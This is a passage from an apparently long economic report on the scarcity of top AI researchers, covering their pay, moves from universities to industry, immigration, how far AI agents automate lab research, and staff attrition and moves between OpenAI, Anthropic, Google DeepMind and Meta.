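The pay of AI researchers has followed a similar pattern. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) studied the earnings of American AI researchers who had published papers. In industry, a researcher at the 99th percentile earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. Average pay in industry rose much less, from $120,000 in 2001–2010 to $158,000 in 2011–2021 for men, and from $88,000 to $113,000 for women. If companies had been short of AI researchers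 in general, average pay would probably have risen more in step with top pay. The figures leave out the value of unexercised share options, and they end four years before Meta's offers to rival labs' staff.

Labs may also pay to keep a researcher away from a rival. The International Center for Law & Economics discusses a working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian on companies that hoard AI talent. It replies by quoting the economist Ronald Coase, who complained that economists look for a monopoly behind any business practice they do not understand. Whatever the motive, hoarding would make researchers scarcer even if labs wanted no more research done than before.

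### Can labs recognise such people in advance?

The $100 million calculation assumes that the lab knows who will find the saving, but Liang doubts that anyone can know this. He compares exploratory research to a "lucky dip" that anyone can reach into, and says he cannot tell whether talent or something else determines who finds what.

Luck alone would produce some impressive records. Suppose 1,000 equally able researchers each lead three projects, and every project has a 5% chance of a major discovery. About seven researchers will make two or more. Labs might bid fiercely for those seven, although they would be no more likely than the other 993 to make a major discovery in their next project.

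In practice, labs know more about a researcher than a list of successes. Former colleagues can tell them who proposed an idea, who found the error that was ruining a run and who was merely on the team. Labs are also paying for more than discoveries. When David Luan spoke of people he would trust with a giant computing budget, he was partly describing people who would not waste it, and such caution may be easier to observe than originality. A good record is therefore worth something, but a lab that bids $100 million is treating a guess about the future as a measured saving.

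Uncertainty about talent can keep experienced people scarce. In *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2009), Marko Terviö modelled an industry in which employers discover how good people are only by giving them important work, and rivals can see the results. An employer that tries a novice bears the cost if the novice fails, but has to pay the market rate to keep one who succeeds, because rivals will make offers. Employers therefore try too few novices and pay high prices for veterans who may be only moderately good. Novices could solve the problem by paying for the chance to prove themselves, but nobody starting out could cover a lab's loss on a failed billion-dollar training run.

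Labs could weaken this trap by testing people on smaller projects, since many useful innovations need only a few chips. But these tests won't show whether someone can judge what will still work at large scale, which is the skill that matters most to the labs.

### The loss of university teachers

Companies also compete with the universities that train their future staff. Akcigit and colleagues at the University of Chicago, the US Census Bureau and the Economic Innovation Group measured how researchers have moved between universities and companies. They matched authors in a large database of academic papers to Census records of employers and quarterly earnings. They counted people as AI researchers if they had published more on AI or a neighbouring topic than in any other field, which gave them 42,000 people between 2001 and 2021. The employment records let them track people who stopped publishing,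 which studies based on papers alone cannot do.

The share of these researchers who worked in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design that underlies today's language models, the growth in departures by younger researchers came entirely from moves to companies more than 20 years old with over 1,000 staff. Around 70% of the academics who left stayed in industry over the following five years.

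Higher pay in industry gave them a strong reason to leave. At the 99th percentile, academic earnings rose only from $301,000 in 2001 to $392,000 in 2021, while the gap with industry widened from about $300,000 to more than $1.5 million.

Akcigit and colleagues counted anyone whose main job was at a university, including some doctoral students, from their first paper onwards, so these departure rates do not measure the loss of teachers alone. A student who graduated and joined Google could count as a departure from academia, even though the university had just trained someone Google wanted to hire. This probably explains part of the high rate among the young. The overall rate is also modest. At 3.4% a year, universities would take about 20 years to lose half of their AI researchers even if they hired nobody new.

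The study period ended before ChatGPT appeared, and professors say that departures have sped up since. Several joined frontier labs in 2026, according to reporting by The Information that 张 cites in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind in March on academic leave. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that departures had risen sharply that year, with far more serious consequences than most people realised.

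He gave no count, and a few departures cannot reduce the number of graduates by much. If each of these four professors would have graduated one PhD student a year, the United States loses four doctorates a year, a tiny fraction of its total in computer science. The effect on the quality of training could be larger. Before Koyejo left, one of his doctoral students had developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, and few American students get that kind of experience at a university.

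How long the shortage lasts depends heavily on whether professors who left for industry return. Gonzalez described an ideal cycle in which academics learn from industry and come back to teach what they have learned. Departures could then eventually ease the shortage, because students would have teachers with frontier experience. But he expects most colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He said that if he had access to a lab's resources, he would find it very hard to return to research with students who have little equipment.

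Professors who stay in industry can still train people, and may train them better on real systems, but they can train only those the company has already hired. An essay on the "AI brain drain" at Schneier on Security argues that universities should not compete with technology companies for star researchers on pay, and that AI should instead help junior researchers who now have few resources. That could considerably increase the supply of competent researchers, but it would not give any of them a frontier training run to lead.

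### Immigration and closed publication

American companies have met much of their demand by hiring people from abroad. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 7,500 AI researchers in American industry in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021. People born outside the United States made up nearly 60% of the increase, and China was the largest source.

That inflow now seems to be shrinking. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year alone, so it had already fallen by about 45% before the last year. Fortune (2026), reporting the same findings, notes that more researchers still enter the country than leave it.

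The 89% may overstate the fall in arrivals. Stanford HAI's chart shows net flows, meaning arrivals minus departures, which can drop steeply even when arrivals do not. If 1,500 people arrive and 600 leave in one year, and 1,000 arrive and 900 leave some years later, the net flow falls by 89%, from 900 to 100, while arrivals fall by only a third. The chart also covers authors and inventors, and Akcigit and colleagues point out that people publish too rarely for papers to reveal a move promptly. A researcher who left Beijing for a Californian lab and stopped publishing might never be counted as an arrival.

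American rules have nevertheless become less welcoming. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The H-1B is the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. The charge is small for a lab that pays someone millions, but it may exceed a junior researcher's first-year salary at a university. Restrictions like this reduce the pool of future top researchers more than they keep out the people who are most sought after now.

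Immigration rules also shift the shortage between countries more than they create it. A Chinese or Indian researcher who cannot move to the United States may join a lab at home or an American company's office in London or Zurich. The world loses out only if the researcher learns less as a result. That is a real risk when most of the largest training projects are in one country, but it shrinks as other countries build data centres.

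Newcomers anywhere can learn from published research, but the leading labs now share less of theirs. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the developers that no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training time of several of their largest systems. Google DeepMind has also made it harder for its staff to publish.

Moving to industry sharply reduces how much researchers publish. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who joined companies with academics of similar age and field who moved to another university. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing 64% fewer papers than expected from the comparison, and their patents had risen more than sixfold. Patents are public too, but a company has little reason to patent a training method that rivals could use undetected, and would normally keep it secret.

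Even so, newcomers have far more to read than they did a decade ago. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. DeepSeek and other Chinese labs release powerful models that anyone can study. OLMo, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, comes with its training data and code. Stanford HAI considers one OLMo model comparable on several tests to xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters (the numbers that a model learns during training). However, a chart in the same chapter shows that OLMo 3 scored 78.1% on a 2025 mathematics competition, while the other models all scored above 91%. Newcomers can thus learn how to build a good model from public work, but they have to join a leading lab to learn how it gets better results.

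### A few scarce people or a scarce occupation?

Fewer teachers, tighter immigration rules and more secrecy slow the growth in qualified people across the whole occupation, and even a small slowdown can make a shortage last much longer. In the earlier example of a field with 1,000 posts and 800 qualified people, the gap closed in about 2.7 years. If these obstacles cut the yearly growth in supply from 25% to 20%, closing it would take more than five years. At 15%, the rate at which demand grows, it would never close. Still, each obstacle has a partial remedy. Companies can teach their own recruits, countries other than the United States can train people, and open models can replace some of what the leading labs no longer publish.

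The shortage of top researchers has different causes from the general shortage and could outlast it by many years. If a lab will hire only from the best hundred researchers in the world, growth in the field doesn't give it more people to choose from. Extra graduates may make those hundred more valuable, because a research leader's good decisions would then improve the work of more people. Top researchers' pay would fall if labs cut their research budgets, or if small experiments became a reliable way to find others who could do the same job. Until then, a lab could fill every junior post within weeks and still pay tens of millions of dollars for someone to lead its next training run.

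## Will AI systems that do research end the shortage?

Labs would need fewer researchers if AI systems could do the research themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company hands a growing share of AI development to its own models. If this went far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic has not reached that point. For now, AI replaces some of researchers' work, which lowers demand for them, but it also multiplies what each of them can achieve, which gives labs a reason to hire more.

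### Fewer people or more projects?

If AI does nine tenths of the work on every project, a lab can run the same projects with a tenth of the people, or keep everyone and run ten times as many projects. The choice depends largely on how much each project costs apart from labour.

A hypothetical lab has 200 researchers who run 100 projects a year. Each project needs two people, at $500,000 each, and $4 million of computing power, so the lab spends $500 million a year. If AI does nine tenths of the researchers' work, the labour cost of a project falls from $1 million to $100,000, but the total cost falls only from $5 million to $4.1 million, even if the AI is free. The same budget then covers about 122 projects, which need only about 24 people.

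To keep all 200 people busy, the lab would have to run 1,000 projects costing $4.1 billion, about eight times its old budget. A lab that tripled its budget every year, as OpenAI was due to do with its computing budget between 2025 and 2026, would reach that level in about two years. But if each experiment also needed three times as much computing every year, because the lab was building ever larger models, the extra money would buy hardly any more experiments, and the lab would still need only about 25 people.

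The researchers who remain might earn far more than before. The original 200 were each responsible for about $2 million of computing a year, while the remaining 24 are each responsible for about $20 million. A researcher who can save 1% of that computing is therefore worth ten times as much, for the same reason that superstars are paid so much. AI could reduce the number of researchers a lab wants while increasing competition for the best ones.

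*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. Doing more of one task cannot fully make up for neglecting another. In the model, better AI can get more work out of each chip, or it can reduce the share of tasks that require a person. If AI only becomes more efficient, the human tasks limit overall progress and the people who do them become more valuable. The need for people shrinks only as AI takes over more kinds of task.

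### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Researchers can sometimes save computing power by thinking harder about which ideas to test, or by designing a small experiment that can replace a large one. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, it is the percentage by which labs increase computing per researcher when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay. At zero, labs use the two inputs in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Economists call the inputs complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

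A standard formula for the research done with computing power *K* and labour *L*, if both carry equal weight, is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. The table shows what different values would mean for a lab that starts with one unit of each.

| Elasticity | Computing per researcher after its relative price halves | Research done after AI multiplies labour by ten, with the same computing |
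|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 1.8 times as much |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| 2.58 | 6 times as much | 4.6 times as much |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double the amount of research. Once AI supplied most of that labour, an extra researcher doing the same work would add almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, to see how the ratio of computing to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic estimate was 2.58, which makes computing and labour close substitutes. When they replaced raw computing power with the number of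 experiments a lab could run at near-frontier scale, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so on this measure extra labour adds almost nothing without more experiments. The results differ because computing became much cheaper over the decade while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive.

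The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures on computing used for research, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments nearly constant, even though the second estimate depends on how that number changed. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also include operations and product staff, and they pieced together many of the wages from job postings and salary websites.

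It is also unclear whether better algorithms would loosen the limit. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that past algorithmic improvements have made experiments more efficient, so a lab could run more of them over time with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that these improvements also make the frontier model more powerful. If an experiment has to keep up with the frontier model to be informative, it still takes the same share of the lab's chips.

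### What the labs reported in late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users used more than $7,000 worth a day.

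People still made most of the important decisions. High-level planning accounted for a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and researchers had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main limit on progress.

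OpenAI also expects computing power to matter more as other limits ease, and events in August suggest that its researchers already have more experiments than chips to run them. In the week after the company imposed extra security rules on work with its Astra model, the number of chips researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so researchers evidently had other uses for the chips ready. In a lab like that, agents that make experiments quicker to prepare may mostly lengthen the queue for chips.

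Google DeepMind's accounts are harder to reconcile. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it with people still involved.

A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He was using the term loosely. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that AI helps Google's researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

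A sudden breakthrough between the two statements is unlikely, since Argon was one of the four models whose rapid release he was explaining. The statements probably differ because a safety report is meant to assess whether research has sped up enough to be dangerous, while an executive giving an interview has an incentive to make the company's progress sound impressive. AI can also be a major help with many steps without speeding up the whole process much, if the remaining steps limit how fast research can go.

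The evidence of faster progress is stronger at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which are easier to automate than choosing what to work on.

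METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, without AI, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. To reach twice the old pace by hiring instead, the company would have needed at least two-thirds more researchers, assuming that a given percentage increase in staff raises progress by at most the same percentage. AI may therefore have done the work of many recruits, but Anthropic could still have wanted to hire them.

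Figures for code output exaggerate the saving. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher there could achieve, although others at METR disagree. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20%, because progress also depends on other kinds of labour, experiments, data and larger training runs.

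Public research shows less change. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at long-running public efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including contests to train small models as fast as possible. It found no appreciable acceleration by August 2026, although language models had contributed to some of the records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early results on a test of innovation that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

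So far, AI has probably reduced the labour needed for each experiment much more than it has reduced labs' demand for good researchers. That could change quickly if agents learn to choose experiments well, the skill labs now pay the most for. It could also change if budgets stop growing, because labs would then have less reason to use the saved labour for extra projects.

### Junior researchers

AI does best at well-defined tasks, which labs have often given to newcomers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools can do some of the tasks expected of junior AI researchers. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during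 2026, and AI replaced this task for one team, which stopped holding office hours and spent the time on other improvements.

Labs publish very little about how many junior researchers they hire, so the best evidence comes from software work in general. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to show that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers fared much better. Over-hiring during the pandemic may explain some of the fall, and frontier labs recruit from a much narrower group.

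Layoffs at a lab don't necessarily mean that AI has replaced anyone. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, saying it wanted to make decisions faster, but spared the new group that included its most expensive recruits. The cuts show that a company can have too many AI staff while having too few of the researchers it most wants.

If labs do cut junior posts, they could prolong the shortage of senior researchers. Suppose a field has 1,000 senior researchers, a tenth of whom leave each year, and 100 juniors replace them after four years of training. If labs halve their junior intake, the number of senior researchers stays at 1,000 for four years. It then falls to 950 in the next year and 905 the year after, and eventually settles at 500. A single lab has little reason to prevent this, because rivals can hire the people it trains. Unless AI can do senior work by then,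 labs will compete for a shrinking group.

AI may also help juniors gain experience sooner. A new researcher with several agents can run many small experiments in the time that one used to take, and learn from more mistakes. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Whether running more experiments gives juniors good judgement depends on whether they make the decisions themselves or just approve what an agent proposes.

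### The closing window

Some researchers think their expertise will not command a premium for much longer, and worry that they will lose bargaining power as AI systems take over more of the work, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Experts disagree about whether they are right. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some observers who think fully automated AI research is coming and others who see the current tools as an ordinary extension of existing software.

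The belief can make people change jobs even if it is wrong. Suppose a researcher earns $3 million a year and expects a 20% raise each year as they learn more about their lab's systems. A rival lab offers $5 million a year with no raises. Over ten years, staying pays about $78 million and moving pays $50 million. But if the researcher expects the premium to disappear after three years, staying pays $10.9 million and moving pays $15 million. In this example, anyone who expects the premium to disappear within six years earns more by leaving.

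One departure can also encourage others, because it makes some of the remaining researchers' team-specific knowledge useless and so gives them less to gain from staying. A lab that also expects to automate its researchers may make departures more likely, because it has little reason to promise them large raises five years ahead.

The same belief could keep some researchers where they are. Someone who thinks their lab will automate research first may want to be there when it happens, and may turn down more money elsewhere. People at other labs who expect the same would have a reason to move there. Lilian Weng reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, although she said she left her start-up because of her health and because she wanted a more focused job.

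Students may also act on the belief that AI will soon do research. If they look ahead, as Ryoo and Rosen think engineering students do, today's very high pay will attract few who expect AI to be doing the work by the time they qualify. If AI then improves more slowly than they expected, the shortage will last longer because too few people trained for the field.

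## How much do researchers move between labs?

Researchers who expect AI to take over their work have a reason to change employers while their skills still command a premium. According to the best public figures, a leading lab typically loses between a tenth and a fifth of its staff each year, somewhat more than the share of engineers that large technology companies lose. That is less movement than the headlines of 2025 and 2026 suggested. But labs seldom publish such figures, so outsiders estimate them from LinkedIn profiles and press reports, and some of the estimates differ widely.

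### How long employees stay

The most widely quoted figures come from a report on technology hiring by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. SignalFire used public LinkedIn profiles to find what share of each company's recruits stayed at least two years. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

News reports differ on which employees the 80% covers. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, wrote that it applied to employees hired over the last two years. That can't be right, because someone who joined six months ago has had no chance to stay for two years. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, described people hired between 2021 and early 2023, which fits SignalFire's original report. SignalFire looked at employees who had joined at least two years earlier and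 counted those still there at the end of their second year. Those two years were over before Meta began bidding for rival labs' researchers in the summer of 2025, so the figures don't cover later departures.

If a company loses the same share *a* of a group every year, the share remaining after two years is *R* = (1 − *a*)². Yearly attrition is therefore

a = 1 − √R

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly attrition |
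|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% |

The firm's next report, SignalFire (2026), found that engineers at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, leave at a rate of about 9% a year, and sales staff and designers at about 13%. The report has no retention figures for individual labs, but these rates provide a baseline. By that standard, Anthropic and DeepMind were close to normal, while OpenAI lost people about twice as fast as the large companies lost engineers. The comparison is a little unfair to the labs, because people in their first two years at a company usually leave more often than longer-serving colleagues.

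These figures also cover employees in general, most of whom may not be researchers. SignalFire found that recruiting, personnel, finance and legal staff made up about a sixth of the workforce at six frontier labs, before counting sales and marketing. Meta's figure covers the whole company, because its AI division has no LinkedIn page of its own. LinkedIn profiles also show when a job ended but not why. Meta announced about 10,000 job cuts in March 2023, so its 64% probably reflects the departure of many people who would have liked to stay.

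Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is too small to be meaningful. Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, so its figure probably covers fewer than 200 people. With 150 recruits and a true rate of 80%, chance alone could move the measured rate by about six points either way. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance.

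### Counting researchers only

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks AI scientists and engineers, comes closer to counting the people labs compete for. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's August 2026 analysis of public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki left out managers, executives, interns, non-technical staff and anyone in a customer-facing role.

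Scher and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 people had contributed to frontier models, so even among Zeki's 20,900 people, most probably work on something else. Zeki's data may also omit moves by people who leave few public traces, such as researchers who have stopped publishing.

### Famous names

Press reports mostly cover the moves of well-known people. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), produced by an automated research tool, lists 41 direct moves between seven labs from January 2025 to late August 2026. Of these, 24 were to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025.

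Counts of researchers moving between labs are unstable. Keenable's *Talent flows out of Google DeepMind and OpenAI* (2026) found 56 moves, of which 20 (36%) were to Meta. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026) used the same tool to search a longer list of labs over the same period, but found only 27 moves, 59% of them to Meta. Keenable warns that it does not check these reports.

The count depends as much on what qualifies as a move as on how thorough the search is. The list of 41 excludes Microsoft, which according to Jackson had reportedly hired about two dozen people from DeepMind by August 2025. It also excludes Apple, although Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. People who left to start companies are excluded too, and they include some of the most important departures of 2026.

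Famous moves are also a tiny part of the total. Forty-one moves in 20 months is about 25 a year. If a tenth of the people Zeki tracks leave their employers each year, that makes roughly 2,000 departures, about 80 times as many. Famous moves are more informative about small start-ups, where most of the senior staff are publicly known. For example, Axios reports that Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year.

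### Arrivals and departures

According to Zeki, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left in 2025, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Zeki puts DeepMind's ratio at about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

These ratios of hires to departures depend heavily on how fast a company is growing, not just on how loyal its researchers are. If two labs each start the year with 100 researchers and lose ten, researchers are equally likely to leave either lab. But if one lab grows by 150%, it has to hire 160 people, including ten replacements, and its ratio is 16 to 1. If the other grows by 25%, it hires 35 people and its ratio is 3.5 to 1.

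You can undo the effect of growth if you know how large it is. Let *g* be a lab's growth over the year and *a* its departures, both as shares of the staff it started with. The ratio of arrivals to departures is *r* = (*g* + *a*)/*a*, which means that

a = g/(r − 1)

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind since 2022. Nolan gives no rate for Meta, so the table uses an assumed rate of 23%, which is Zeki's rate for the sector.

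| Lab and period | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth | Departures as a share of starting staff | Departures as a share of average staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 22 | 152% | 7% | 4% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 5.7 | 97% | 21% | 14% |
| Meta, 2025 | 3 | 23% (assumed) | 12% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind, second quarter of 2023 | 12 | 27% | 2% | 2% |
| Google DeepMind, third quarter of 2026 | 2 | 27% | 27% | 24% |

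The last column is fairer for fast-growing labs, because some of the people who left during the year had joined after it began. OpenAI's ratio is nearly twice Meta's, but OpenAI probably lost a larger share of its researchers, unless Meta's research staff grew by about a third or more that year. Anthropic still does best, but its lead over Meta is smaller when measured by departure rate (well under half of Meta's) than by ratio (seven times Meta's).

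All these rates are rough because Zeki's growth figures are averages over about four years, while the ratios cover a single year or quarter. A lab whose growth has slowed will have lost fewer people than the table suggests. OpenAI's rate is still close to the 18% implied by SignalFire's retention figure. Anthropic's 4% is well below SignalFire's 10.6%, perhaps because its researchers are more loyal than its other employees, or because staff had more reason to stay as the company became more valuable.

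SignalFire's own published ratios are completely different. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* lists them as 2.68 engineers hired for each one lost at Anthropic, 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. Anthropic's ratio seems implausibly low for a company growing so fast. If it had only doubled its engineering staff in a year at that ratio, it would have lost the equivalent of 60% of the engineers it started with, which it could not have done while keeping 80% of its recruits for two years. SignalFire may have missed many new hires who had not yet updated their profiles. According to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and too young for anyone to assess their retention easily.

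### "Eight times more likely"

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. It put the ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic at nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Many news articles repeated the claim, usually as evidence that people would rather work at Anthropic.

If the ratio compares the number of people who moved in each direction, it depends on the sizes of the two labs. For example, if one lab has 800 engineers, another has 200, and 1% of the engineers at each move to the other every year, eight people join the small lab and two join the large one. The ratio is four to one in favour of the small lab, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch.

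Pasricha reports that OpenAI grew from 375 employees to 770 during 2023, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. OpenAI therefore had 4.4 times as many employees as Anthropic early in the year and 2.6 times as many later. If eight people moved to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI, an OpenAI employee was about two to three times as likely to switch as an Anthropic employee.

Vacancies matter too, and a large company usually has more of them. OpenAI added 395 people in that period and Anthropic 215. If the same share of staff had left each company and chosen among the new posts at random, about 2.4 people would have gone from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one going back. The actual ratio was more than three times that, so Anthropic did have an advantage, either because engineers preferred it or because it recruited harder, but the advantage was much smaller than eightfold. SignalFire said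 some of the imbalance was to be expected, since Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team.

### Google DeepMind's losses

DeepMind has had the most visible trouble keeping its researchers. By Zeki's count, it hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, that ratio had fallen to about two to one, though DeepMind was still growing.

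Slower hiring could explain much of the fall in DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures from 12 to 2. If DeepMind lost 5% of its researchers a year throughout, its growth slowed from 55% a year to 5%. If it instead grew by 27% a year throughout, annual departures rose from about 2% of staff to 27%. The truth is probably between these extremes. SignalFire's retention figure implies that DeepMind lost about 12% of its recruits a year in the middle of the period, which would give a ratio of about 3.3 at 27% growth.

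Both ends of the comparison are unusual. Google merged its Google Brain research group into DeepMind in April 2023, and if Zeki counted any of those transfers as arrivals, the early ratio is too high. The latest quarter was not over when Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, and it included a well-publicised group of departures. Any new recruits who had not yet updated their profiles would have been missed, lowering the ratio further.

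DeepMind has also lost ground as a recruiter in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Its share of research and advanced-engineering hires there fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, partly because other labs arrived. If hiring in the region grew at Zeki's sector-wide rate of 23% a year for three years, DeepMind's own hiring fell by about 30%, a serious drop but much smaller than the fall in its share.

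Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, a total of 60%. If DeepMind was losing 12% to 24% of its researchers a year, then 7% to 14% of its researchers were moving to these three rivals each year. The other 40% of leavers went elsewhere, including to Microsoft and start-ups. AI Tech Connect, citing a count by the news site tech.eu, reports that 112 former DeepMind employees had founded or planned to found companies in an 18-month period.

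Zeki's figures also suggest that DeepMind gained specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. Zeki concluded that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in these areas, because the specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one it lost, so about 31 specialists joined for every 19 who left, even though they became a smaller part of its staff. DeepMind may still have lost experience if the specialists who left were more senior than those who joined.

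### The exits of 2026

Some of the people who left in 2026 were very senior. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence. Within a day of each other in June, Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper. Google's share price fell by almost 7% on the Monday after the news, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026). DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, replied that DeepMind was winning its share of the talent market and still had the broadest group of researchers in the industry.

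More researchers left on 5 August, when Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, announced that he was founding a start-up called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Constantin (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Gemini lost both of its remaining co-leads as a result. The same day, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman, while Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Google told Axios that the two announcements were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

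Dean's departure was a different kind of loss from Jumper's. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power. Dean said that a team outside a public company can make decisions that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. Google no longer employs Discovery Loop's four founders, but it will benefit if they succeed, which it can't expect when researchers join Anthropic or OpenAI.

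### Why did they leave?

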